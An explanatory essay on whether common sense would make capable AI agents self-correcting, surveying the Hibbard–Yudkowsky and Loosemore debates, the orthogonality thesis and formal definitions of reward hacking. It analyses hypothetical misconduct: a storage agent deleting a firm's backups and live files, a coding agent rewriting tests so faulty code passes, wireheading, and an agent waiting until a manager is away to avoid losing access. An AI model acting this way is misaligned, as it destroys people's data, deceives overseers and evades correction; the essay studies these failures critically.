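# Would common sense make capable AI agents as self-correcting as people?

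## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a file system and reacting to the results. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may delete the wrong file before anyone can step in. As companies give agents longer and more consequential work, it matters more whether the agents can catch their own errors. One common view is that a truly intelligent agent would have the common sense to see when it was doing something absurd and stop, as a person would. This view bears on everyday reliability and on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many accounts of such a catastrophe involve a very capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal to the end.

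The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell defended the view in a public debate on AI risk. She criticized a story in which people ask a superintelligent system to fix climate change and it decides to eliminate them because they emit the carbon. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes her as calling it a fallacy to suppose that a machine could surpass people in every respect and still not understand why they had made the request. The essay replies that understanding what people mean does not give a system the goal of doing it.

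The claim is really a chain of three:

1. Capability brings common sense: a system that becomes good enough at hard tasks will also pick up everyday understanding.
2. Common sense brings self-correction: a system with everyday understanding will use it to find and mend its own errors.
3. Self-correction at the human level makes agents safe enough for the work people give them.

Each link can fail while the other two hold. The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a small example of capability without common sense in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (2021). It comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze to marked places. Researchers built a program that solved Sokoban puzzles at a superhuman level, apparently without learning what every human player quickly does, that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. The program only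 solved Sokoban puzzles, and a more general system might be different. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes the performance of leading general-purpose systems as "jagged", with gold-medal results on mathematical olympiad questions but failures at some seemingly simple tasks. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban example, since a system can fail a simple task for reasons other than missing everyday knowledge.

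An agent might also have plenty of common sense and still not correct itself. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its programmer smile. The AI knows that the programmer meant something else, but its goal is still the smile. The failure doesn't require such a strange goal, since people who know that gas is dangerous sometimes leave the burner on after dinner.

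Even if agents could correct themselves as well as people do, that might not be enough to prevent serious harm. The psychologist James Reason observes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that the harm an error does depends far more on the circumstances than on its mental causes. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but a wrongly handled control at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986 was one necessary part of a disaster. The operators noticed that something was wrong. *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of one of Reason's books, reports that a slip had left the reactor at too low a power, and that the operators tried to raise it, failed, and continued their test in violation of the safety procedures. It would be alarming to have an agent that was only as good at correcting itself as those operators in a control room, even though the same agent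 would be acceptable in a kitchen.

The conclusion needs all three links to hold, so doubts about them compound. Someone who gives each link an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together about a 51 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even if a link fails, agents would not necessarily be dangerous, because people can check an agent's work, limit what it can access, or keep copies of what it might destroy, all without relying on its common sense.

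### Common sense

Researchers have not settled on one definition of common sense. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) lists a general understanding of how the physical world works, a basic understanding of human motives and behaviour, and the facts that an average adult knows. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) gives the examples that dropped objects fall and that it is polite to say "thank you" when making a request. One definition surveyed in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) distinguishes commonsense knowledge from encyclopedic and expert knowledge. For example, people know without looking it up that a person cannot walk from Central Park to the Golden Gate Bridge in fifteen minutes.

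All of this is knowledge of the physical and social world. The claim about agents also depends on understanding what a request leaves unsaid. Speakers omit most of what they rely on because it is obvious. When somebody says "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York", an example from the concept paper, the hearer assumes without thinking that the speaker was in the aeroplane. Similarly, a manager who asks for a lower storage bill assumes, without saying so, that the firm will still have its accounts afterwards.

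Common sense here means both everyday knowledge of how things and people work and a grasp of what a speaker leaves unsaid in a request. An agent or a person can have one without the other. An agent might know what backups are for and still read "cut the bill" as an order without exceptions. A new employee might guess that the manager would hate to lose anything important, but have no idea which files are important.

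In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively to achieve ordinary, practical goals, so having the knowledge is not enough. They point out that a person who tells another to use a little common sense wants them to act on what they know, not recite it, typically when something unusual interrupts a routine. This seems right about people, but using it as a definition would settle part of the dispute by wording, since any agent that failed to act on what it knew would by definition lack common sense. If common sense means only the knowledge, whether agents use it remains an empirical question.

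Häggström also warns that people tend to call any ability in which humans still outperform AI "common sense". If the term is used that way, capability trivially implies common sense for a machine that has caught up with people in everything, but we learn nothing about machines that are ahead in some abilities and behind in others, which include every system built so far.

A related term, robustness, means continuing to act sensibly when conditions are unfamiliar or something has gone wrong. Brachman and Levesque describe its opposite, brittleness, as a failure to produce reasonable outcomes just outside a system's expertise. They trace much of it to the lack of any common sense to fall back on. A robust agent can still be unsafe, because it could handle every surprise well while pursuing a goal that nobody wanted it to have.

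### How developers train agents

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which developers train in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing. Most of its everyday knowledge comes from this writing, which contains many descriptions of how objects, offices and quarrels work. In the second stage, training by reward, the model produces answers or sequences of actions, each receives a score, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people who judge the answers, a second model that imitates their judgments, or an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests.

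Any such score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the developers' goal. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a coding agent that cannot fix a fault might rewrite the test so that the faulty program passes. *Superintelligence 12* mentions the extreme case, "wireheading", in which a system with access to its own reward signal manipulates the signal directly and need not do the task.

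Because training has these two stages, common sense may not make a model self-correcting. The model learns what people want from text, but reward shapes what it does, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* finds some hope in the same facts. Pre-training gives the model well-formed concepts, so a limited set of human judgments can point it towards the right ones, and it extends those preferences to new cases remarkably well. The essay leaves open whether the result would hold up after further learning or in unfamiliar circumstances, when self-correction would matter most.

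### Noticing, diagnosing, repairing

Self-correction means noticing, diagnosing and repairing one's own error without outside help. Success at one of these steps does not ensure success at the next. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), the design researcher Don Norman describes driving with his family from San Diego to the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. They noticed more and more billboards for Las Vegas casinos and thought it strange, but common sense gave them a plausible but wrong explanation, that the casinos advertised heavily. They had in fact missed a turn. They discovered this nearly two hours later, and by the time they had driven back they had lost four hours.

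People who drive to the wrong place can drive back, but an agent that has permanently deleted the only copy of a file can't restore it, even if it notices the loss and diagnoses it perfectly.

Norman also describes how Toyota divides this work among different people. A worker who sees a faulty part can pull a cord that stops the assembly line. Experts then gather and ask "Why?" until they reach the root cause, which they fix so that the fault cannot recur. An agent that corrects itself has to do all of this itself, and when it looks for the cause of an error, it may still have the gap in knowledge that led to it.

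### Slips, mistaken plans and mistaken goals

Some kinds of error are harder to notice than others. Norman and Reason divided human errors into slips, in which a person does something they did not intend, and mistakes, in which a person does what they intended but the plan or the goal is wrong. Reason once made a slip, as Darby retells it, when a hungry cat howled at him while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. For AI agents, it helps to divide mistakes further into mistaken plans, which do not serve the goal even when carried out as intended, and mistaken goals, which differ from what the people who set them wanted.

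Suppose a firm tells an agent to cut its online storage bill. The agent rightly decides to delete a folder of temporary files named "invoices-tmp", but deletes "invoices" instead. This is a slip, the right action on the wrong object. To notice it, the agent has to see that what it did differs from what it meant to do. A fresh list of folders would show this, because "invoices-tmp" would still be there and "invoices" would be gone. Norman considers slips of action relatively easy to detect for this reason, but only if there is feedback, so an agent that never looks at the list would miss the slip.

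In a second version, the agent understands that the firm wants to pay less and keep what it needs. It finds that backups make up half the bill, assumes that they merely duplicate files stored elsewhere, and deletes them without asking whether anyone needs them. Every command does what the agent intended, and the bill falls, so the record of its actions contains no mismatch. To recognize the mistake, the agent would have to notice a fact about the firm, such as that those backups held the only surviving copy of last year's contracts. Reason remarks that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may argue over them even once discovered. Someone at the firm might well argue that it was keeping too many backups anyway. But once the agent learns about the contracts, its own goal gives it a reason to count the deletion as an error. Common sense could also have prevented the deletion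 by prompting the agent to ask first.

Now suppose that the agent's only goal is a low bill. It deletes the backups, then the live files, largest first, until the firm owes almost nothing. An outsider who found only the backups missing could not tell whether a mistyped name, a bad assumption or a wrong goal had caused the loss. Restoring the files would repair the damage from a slip, but an agent with the wrong goal would still have reason to delete them again.

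To notice its error, this last agent would have to see that its aim differs from what the firm wanted, and none of its ordinary checks would reveal that. The folders it meant to remove are gone, the plan worked and the number is down. Norman writes that there is seldom anything to signal an inappropriate goal, and that careful monitoring can make matters worse, because actions that go as planned add confidence in the decision behind them. Reason's working definition of error, which Darby quotes, is a planned sequence of activities that fails to achieve its desired goal for reasons other than chance. By that definition the agent has made no error, because it achieved its goal, and that goal is mistaken only by comparison with what other people wanted.

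Common sense would tell such an agent that the staff will be furious, but a correct prediction of anger is a reason to stop only if the agent's goal gives that anger some weight. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues more generally that an agent reflecting on its goal needs some criterion for judging it, and that this criterion is the goal it already holds. If the agent did stop because of the staff, its goal must have included something besides a low bill.

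## The argument that an intelligent agent would notice a mistaken goal

Many people would say that an agent which deletes a firm's live files to lower its storage bill is not very intelligent. An early dispute about this reaction began with a proposal published in 2001 by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Developers would first build simple machines that learned to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then permanently build that ability into the reward system of a much more intelligent machine, so that it was rewarded whenever people were happy. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes on the risks of advanced AI, used the proposal as an example of failure in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked whether a system that had learned from pictures of smiling people would also classify a microscopic drawing of a smiley face as happy.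 If so, a superintelligence with that reward might fill the galaxy with such drawings.

Hibbard (2006), who saw a draft two years before the book came out, objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that the scenario contradicts itself, because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. Most later versions of the common-sense argument have this form.

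Yudkowsky (2006), in the e-mail *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that Hibbard had confused the ability to tell two pictures apart with the ability to classify them. The first requires only the pictures, since any dot that differs shows that they are not the same. The second also requires a rule for what counts as happiness, which the pictures do not contain. Suppose that the training examples are three smiling faces, labelled "plus", and some dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled "minus". The rule "smiling people" fits all these labels, and so does "anything shaped like a smile". The two rules give different results only for things like microscopic smiley faces, which were not among the examples. A superintelligence would see that a smiley face differs from a human face, and could still count both as happiness.

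*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) calculates how many rules a machine could learn from labelled pictures. A black-and-white picture 256 dots on each side has 65,536 dots, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A sorting rule assigns plus or minus to every one of them, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each new labelled picture eliminates half of the remaining rules, so even a million examples leave an unimaginable number. Examples alone therefore do not fix a machine's goal, which also depends on which rules its learning method favours. This does not make the smiley-face rule likely, because people face the same range of possibilities and still mostly agree about what a smile is.

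Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about army researchers who wanted a network to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. He never found an original source for the story and acknowledges that it may be untrue. Melanie Mitchell's Quanta Magazine essay *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a similar case, in which an image classifier did suspiciously well because it relied on how long each file took to open. The different classes of image were stored in databases with slightly different access times.

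Three days after Yudkowsky's e-mail, Hibbard (2006) replied that people constantly depend on agreeing with one another about categories, and that they agree almost unanimously about what a human is. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". By adding this condition, Hibbard concedes that intelligence alone is not enough and that the machine must also gain from agreeing with people.

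Hibbard (2006) had already revised his proposal to meet this condition, as he explained in an earlier e-mail. One set of learning processes would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, with human agreement as its reward. A second set would learn how to act, with the happiness that the first set recognized as its reward. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the old proposal, because a machine rewarded for human agreement needs a rule for what counts as agreement, and microscopic loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" might satisfy that rule.

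Later events favour Hibbard on the narrow question of recognition. Language models have learned ordinary human categories from text, and a current one can explain why a drawing of a smile is not a happy person. But *Magical Categories* also considers a machine that has learned exactly which expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While it is weak, it can obtain smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces in a permanent smile. Better recognition of smiles would not help, because these would be real human faces and the developers had rewarded smiles when they wanted happiness.

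### Loosemore's contradiction

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) turned Hibbard's complaint into a fuller argument. His main example is a superintelligence programmed to maximize human happiness, which decides to rewire human brains so that people are happiest when they sit quietly in jars. Loosemore remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

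He begins by arguing that a superintelligent agent would know that its own reasoning is fallible. It would know that many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundary in the world, that new information can overturn its current beliefs, and that the probabilities it works with may be wrong. It would also know that limited time and memory force it to cut its searches short, so a conclusion can depend on exactly where it stopped.

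Its makers then tell it that the jars are an error and that it should stop. They argue that its reasoning can lead to conclusions that sharply contradict the evidence, and that a design fault making it act against their intentions is a perfect example.

In the scenarios Loosemore attacks, the agent hears this and carries on. He argues that it could do so only by treating its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An agent cannot coherently act on that doctrine while knowing how often its reasoning may fail. Loosemore finds it incredible that any intelligent system could tolerate the contradiction, let alone one so capable that nobody could stop it. His particular target is *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), which describes a genie with enormous powers that recognizes only precise specifications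 of rules and values. He contends that such literalness amounts to the same doctrine.

He concludes that even a very badly designed agent of this kind would make itself safe. It would discover the fault in its own design and look for a compromise. The best compromise would be a new design that takes into account as much context as possible, so the agent would rebuild itself that way. It would also give a secure place to its "checking code", a part of the program that compares the agent's goals with what the programmers said they intended.

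Loosemore and Yudkowsky disagree about how much protection comes from code that makes a machine check with its programmers before acting. Yudkowsky called the idea extremely good, according to Loosemore, but also warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult its programmers first would rewire them before doing so. This is a good question, because the brain-rewiring example treats the check as a quantity the agent tries to increase, not as a rule it must follow before every action. An agent that followed the rule would have to ask permission for the rewiring. Still, the rule protects people only if the developers have managed to give it authority over everything else the agent does, whereas Loosemore's argument was meant to show that even a badly designed agent would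 end up safe.

### Many weak constraints

Loosemore thinks the frightening scenarios come from picturing only one kind of machine, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI". Each basic element in such a machine stands for something in the world. The machine combines these elements into statements and applies rules of inference to them. Its goals are also statements. It breaks each goal into smaller goals and picks the plan that scores highest on a formula for how desirable the outcome would be. If the formula leaves something out, nothing else in the machine makes up for the omission.

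Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation". The system's basic elements need not mean anything individually, and they influence one another through many weak constraints, which the system can violate at some penalty. The elements keep changing state until they settle into a pattern that satisfies the constraints fairly well overall. Loosemore expects the same process to govern the system's motives, so that no single misstated goal could control its behavior. He notes that in 2014 nobody had built a logical machine with anything like general human ability, whereas about seven billion people were working examples of swarm relaxation.

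A small calculation shows the appeal of this idea. Suppose a system gives a plan penalty points for each constraint it violates: 3 if people lack intense pleasure, 2 if they have not agreed to the plan, and 2 if the plan cuts them off from their friends. Putting people in jars violates the last two constraints and gets 4 points. Helping them in ordinary ways leaves them without intense pleasure and gets 3, so the system chooses ordinary help. Consent and friendship together outweigh pleasure, even though neither is an absolute rule.

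But if training had set the penalty for missing pleasure at 5, the same system would have chosen the jars. The design spreads the goal over many constraints, but something still has to set their weights. People's weights come from evolution and upbringing, and they don't always turn out well. A con artist is very good at taking context into account, including how his victim will feel, but he gives the victim's objections hardly any weight.

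Since 2014 developers have built systems with broad abilities, and these resemble Loosemore's second design more than his first. Language models are large neural networks, and few of their components have a clear meaning by themselves. They handle vague requests far better than a machine that works from explicit definitions could. This supports his view that literal-minded machines would not become generally intelligent, but it is weaker support for his view of motivation, because training by reward still adjusts the whole network towards whatever earns a high score.

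### Whether goals come with intelligence

Mitchell makes a more ambitious argument in her Quanta Magazine essay than she did in the public debate. She recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". When something she typed produced an error, she could type DWIM and the computer would guess what she had intended, often correctly. She regards alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, as a modern version of this problem. She disputes the picture of a machine that surpasses people at every mental task yet lacks common sense and needs people to insert its goals.

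She writes that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports this picture. In people, intelligence is closely tied to goals and values, a sense of self, and a particular social and cultural environment. She also says that the idea of a pure intelligence separate from these things has led to many failed predictions in the history of AI. She thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent system would have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

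On this account, the agent would have no foolish inserted goal to notice. The evidence is limited because it comes almost entirely from humans, who all share a recent evolutionary history. Language models are a second case but fit her account only partly. They acquire much of what they know from human culture, as she would expect, but developers then use rewards to change their behaviour considerably.

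Her account is also less reassuring than it may seem. If nobody can easily choose an agent's goals, the agent may develop goals that nobody wanted, which are mistaken goals in the sense used here. Human upbringing likewise produces both generous and cruel people, often of similar intelligence.

Mitchell is also closer to Yudkowsky on one point than the public dispute suggests. She doubts that the method that taught a simulated robot to do backflips will teach a machine kindness, because ethical ideas depend so heavily on context. Even truthfulness has exceptions that are hard to list, such as protecting someone's privacy or safety. Yudkowsky similarly describes the problem as communicating categories that no set of examples can fully define. Mitchell concludes that machines first need humanlike concepts, while Yudkowsky concludes that a machine could have those concepts and still not use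 them as its makers hoped.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He holds that intelligence includes interpreting a speaker's intentions in context and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so engineers could hardly forget to install these abilities. This seems right about interpretation, since an agent that could not work out what people meant would do badly at most work that involves people. But an agent weighs conflicting goals only among the goals it has. The storage agent could skillfully weigh a low bill this month against a low bill next year without ever considering the firm's contracts.

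### The reply that the agent would understand and not care

Defenders of the risk argument mostly grant that a superintelligence would understand its makers, but they deny that this would change what it does. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), from which Loosemore quotes at length, Yudkowsky suggests that his critics imagine a ghost in the machine, an agent that already has decent motives, receives its code as a set of instructions, and reads them as the programmer meant them. He argues that there is no such reader, because the code causes everything the agent does, including any reinterpreting of code. Programmers can try to write a "Do What I Mean" instruction, but they can get that wrong too.

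This reply rests on the orthogonality thesis, which is now usually cited in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A longer version by Yudkowsky, quoted in Caplan (2016), includes the claims that AI systems are not automatically nice and that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who truly judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. If that held for every possible mind, a superintelligence that worked out what was right would have some motive to do it. Bryan Caplan, an economist sceptical of the wider argument, agrees that AI systems are not automatically nice but finds the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge.

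The thesis is a claim about what is possible. It is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligent agent *must* notice that its goal is mistaken and drop it. It doesn't show how likely developers are to build an agent with a bad goal, and some combinations of intelligence and goal may be far more likely than others when the agent learns from human writing. Someone can fully accept the thesis and still think that most agents trained with today's methods will turn out reasonably decent, but they would need evidence about the training to show it.

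Loosemore's critics made the same reply to him directly in an online discussion, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* The opening post agrees with him that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky believes it. It argues that the superintelligence will listen to its programmers' protests, update its beliefs and understand that they now regard its goal as a mistake, but will carry on because its goal never included doing what they want. Participants refer to this position by the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care.

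Loosemore answered that his critics had missed his point. He wrote that he had meant the doctrine as shorthand for something Yudkowsky and others openly say, that the agent sticks to a literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that its action conflicts with that goal. He had not meant that the agent is certain of its beliefs. He thought that critics who repeated that the genie doesn't care were repeating the incoherence his paper had exposed.

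One participant noticed that Loosemore was describing two different failures: an agent might do something stupid because it believes its reasoning is correct, or it might realize the action is stupid and do it anyway. The name "infallibility" suits the first much better, and his list of reasons why an agent would doubt itself applies mainly to it. Loosemore saw no substantial difference between the two and said he had meant something close to the second. He blamed any remaining vagueness on the people who had proposed such agents without thinking them through.

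He also conceded that certain kinds of planning mechanism would produce exactly the behaviour in the scenarios. This did not worry him, because he thought a machine that behaved so incoherently throughout its development would never learn enough about the world to outsmart humanity.

This is probably his best argument, but its force depends on whether the fault lies in the agent's understanding or in its goal. An agent that chose the jars because it reads every sentence literally would also misread contracts, warnings and jokes, so it would do badly at almost everything, including any attempt to escape control. The storage agent, by contrast, understands the staff's e-mails, predicts their anger correctly and plans well, and its behaviour is consistent once one knows that it wants a low bill. Having a different goal from its makers need not make it any worse at learning about the world.

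Another commenter proposed "goal infallibility" as a better name for what the risk argument assumes. An agent can doubt all its beliefs about how to reach its goal and still be unable to conclude that the goal itself is wrong. If it can revise its goal, then the process that revises it is the agent's real, fixed goal. A different participant objected that calling this process a goal stretches the word. A program that crashes is following its code, but nobody says that its goal was to crash. On this view, whether an agent's goals stay fixed depends on its design.

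The objection is correct, and an agent's goals aren't guaranteed to stay stable, but this does little to support the optimistic conclusion. If the goals can drift, they may drift towards what the agent's makers wanted or away from it, and the agent's intelligence does not alone determine which.

Loosemore then suggested dropping the special status of final goals. People readily revise an instrumental goal, one they pursue as a means, when it stops serving its purpose. Developers could make "be friendly" an instrumental goal, so that the agent would revise its idea of friendliness when the results looked wrong. When another participant asked what the final goal would then be, Loosemore described a long, deliberately vague and generous statement about friendliness and not going to extremes. The participant replied that this comes close to telling the machine to "do it right". Loosemore doubted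 that goals written in language would work and preferred a mass of contextual constraints. Developers would have to get the statement or the constraints roughly right before the agent could use them to correct itself.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its prediction that AI will surpass people and escape their control refers to general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, which includes thinking about what is worth doing. Its orthogonality thesis, the claim that any intelligence can go with any goal, refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between its premises is invalid. Müller and Cannon contend that if "intelligence" has the broad meaning throughout, a superintelligent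 agent could reflect on its goal, which would put the orthogonality thesis in doubt.

Häggström replied to this argument in print that an agent can judge its goal only by the goal it already holds. A storage agent whose goal is a low bill would judge that goal by whether having it leads to low bills, and would find that it does.

This objection works well against an agent with one simple goal. It is less decisive for people, who have many loosely connected aims and sometimes change one in light of the others. Someone who works only for money may stop doing so after remembering how much they once enjoyed music. An AI agent with a similar mixture of aims might revise some of them too. But the person changed because they already cared a little about music, and an agent would likewise need to care at least a little about what its makers meant in order to correct a mistaken goal.

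Defenders of the risk argument can also answer the charge of equivocation fairly simply, by using "intelligence" throughout to mean skill at achieving goals across a very wide range of situations. Mitchell quotes a similar definition from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says roughly that an entity is intelligent if it chooses actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. To escape people's control, an agent would need to understand them, plan ahead and perhaps persuade them, and these abilities all count as skill at achieving goals. Müller and Cannon would then need to show that nothing can become that skilled without also coming to want what people want. Mitchell suspects something like this, but the evidence she offers is about human minds.

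### When an objection is a reason to stop

Loosemore argues that an agent that knows it can be wrong, and whose makers say it is wrong, would conclude that it should change its plan. Whether that conclusion follows depends on the agent's goal, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose two agents with the same common sense manage a firm's storage. Deleting the backups would save 100 dollars, but the firm would lose 1,000 dollars if it turned out to need them. Both agents at first put the chance of that at 5 percent. One aims at what the firm wants, so it values the deletion at 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 dollars and goes ahead. The other aims only at a low bill, so it values the deletion at 100 dollars.

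Before either agent has deleted anything, a manager writes that the plan is a terrible mistake. Both agents take her seriously and raise their estimate of the chance that the firm needs the backups to 90 percent. For the first agent, the deletion is now worth 100 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −800 dollars, so it stops. For the second, the deletion is still worth 100 dollars. The second agent doesn't think itself infallible, since it revised its belief about the firm as much as the first did. It can accept that the manager considers the deletion a mistake and still correctly believe that the deletion lowers the bill.

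The message is useful to the second agent only if it suggests that the manager might take away its access. Losing access would affect future bills, so the agent might wait until she is on holiday. From outside, this could look like self-correction for a while. *Magical Categories* describes much the same problem in a machine that behaves well only while it is weak.

Loosemore can fairly reply that his scenario was never about an agent like the second one. The makers programmed his agent to pursue human happiness, and people's protests are surely evidence about their happiness. If the agent's goal were happiness in the ordinary sense, he would be right, because the protests would count heavily against the jars and an agent that ignored them would be reasoning badly by its own standards. A participant in the online discussion describes a different agent, whose goal is to make people's brain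 chemistry resemble a sample from its training data. Protests are no evidence of whether that chemistry matches. The makers of either agent might sincerely have described it as programmed to make people happy.

Whether the agent corrects itself thus depends on what goal its makers actually gave it, which Loosemore takes for granted. The redesign he predicts has the same problem. The agent has a reason to rebuild itself around its makers' intentions if it already gives them some weight. Otherwise, it would expect to achieve less by rebuilding itself. Developers also have to shape the goal while the system is still learning, before it understands people well enough to help them choose, and by the time it does, it may have no reason to help.

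The argument from common sense still makes one kind of disaster story hard to believe, in which a superintelligence destroys people because it took an instruction literally and didn't understand what the speaker meant. The story of the machine that eliminates humanity to fix the climate is an example, if the machine is supposed to have misunderstood the request. Today's language models already understand ordinary requests much better than that.

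The same thing could happen if the machine understood the request but had learned to pursue something else, such as a number on a carbon gauge. Developers could cause this without writing a literal instruction, by training the machine on a proxy. More common sense might even make the fault harder to find, since an agent that understood its makers well could predict which behaviour would worry them.

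Common sense is much more useful to an agent that aims, even imperfectly, at what people mean. Such an agent has a reason to treat an objection as evidence that it has made a mistake, and the better it understands people, the more of its mistakes it can find. The essay that quotes Mitchell's debate remark takes a similar middle position, arguing that developers could use an agent's understanding of people to help set its goal. How far current models act on what they understand is an empirical question.

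## Designs that make an agent check its goals with people

An agent that roughly aims at what people want can use common sense to find its remaining mistakes, so a great deal depends on whether developers can give it such an aim. Goal specification means stating a goal, or training an agent to have one, so that pursuing it produces what people intended. Developers can compare a proxy for their intention with the intention itself only in the cases they think to examine. The two may agree in all of those cases but differ in one that nobody examined, and a capable agent that searches for high scores on the proxy may well find such a case.

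### When a proxy is safe to pursue

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of clean rooms. Rewarding only the attic can reverse the ranking, because a clean attic then scores 1 while a clean bedroom and kitchen together score 0, although the owner values the first result at 1 point and the second at 2.

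Their general definition compares policies, which are rules for what the agent does in each situation. J_true(A) and J_proxy(A) are the average total true reward and proxy reward that policy A earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies A and B such that J_true(A) < J_true(B) but J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B). If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

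Unhackable proxies are rare once an agent can act with some randomness. The proxy that ignores only the kitchen, for example, was safe without randomness but no longer is. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 for the owner. A robot that cleans the attic 40 percent of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores lower on the proxy, at 0.4, but higher for the owner, at 1.4.

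The main theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning roughly that the agent can start from some policy and vary all its action probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give all policies the same score, unless the true reward is constant. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy are considered, because that set also contains an open set.

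For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in their conditions by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, not all lie on one line. Developers who cannot write down the true reward still have no easy way to recognize such a proxy.

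It is uncertain how much this matters for real agents. A language model can encounter far more situations than it has parameters, so the set of policies it can represent probably contains no open set, and the main theorem does not strictly apply. Skalse and colleagues give examples showing that the theorem's conclusion holds for some infinite sets of this kind and fails for others. They also say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts harmless reversals. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would score badly on its proxy and well on the true reward, but nobody expects training to find that policy.

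*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a later, less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before further training. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to what developers worry about, and an imperfect proxy can count as unhackable under it.

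Even the right goal doesn't entirely remove the problem, because an agent also needs a model of how the world responds to its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a similar fault, in which an agent's model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that this fault is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and derives a limited planning horizon within which the agent can avoid a milder version of it. Common sense makes an agent's model better but not perfect, so an agent that plans far ahead still has reason to check its results along the way.

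### Pointing an agent at what it already knows

A person asked to clean the attic would know without being told that the kitchen mattered too. Language models contain this knowledge too, and developers might use it instead of listing everything people value. Seth Herd takes this position in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023). He accepts the critics' reply to Mitchell, but thinks many of them wrongly concluded that an agent's knowledge was irrelevant to giving it a good goal.

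Herd traces this conclusion to an old expectation that a system might suddenly become superintelligent during training. Given that risk, its developers would have to set its goal before it learned anything, and so could not use what it learned. Deep networks have instead improved fairly predictably, so developers can pause training when the system understands people reasonably well but is still too weak to resist them, set its goal then, and continue.

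Training by reward from human judgments already does this to some extent, but Herd does not consider it promising as the only safeguard. He has more hope for agents built around a language model that take their goals from ordinary sentences, including an instruction to do what a particular person wants. The agent would use its grasp of language to fill in what the sentence leaves out. He also describes a plan by the researcher Steve Byrnes for systems with a "critic", a part that judges how good a situation is. Developers would get the system to think about human flourishing, record which units in its network became active, and set the critic to value that pattern of activity.

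All three methods depend on the developers identifying the right concept. A pattern that is active when the system thinks about human flourishing might also represent what people like to read about human flourishing, and developers would find it hard to tell the two apart during a pause in training. Herd himself expects the system's values to fit human values only loosely at first, and doubts that training will stay predictable once a system directs its own learning.

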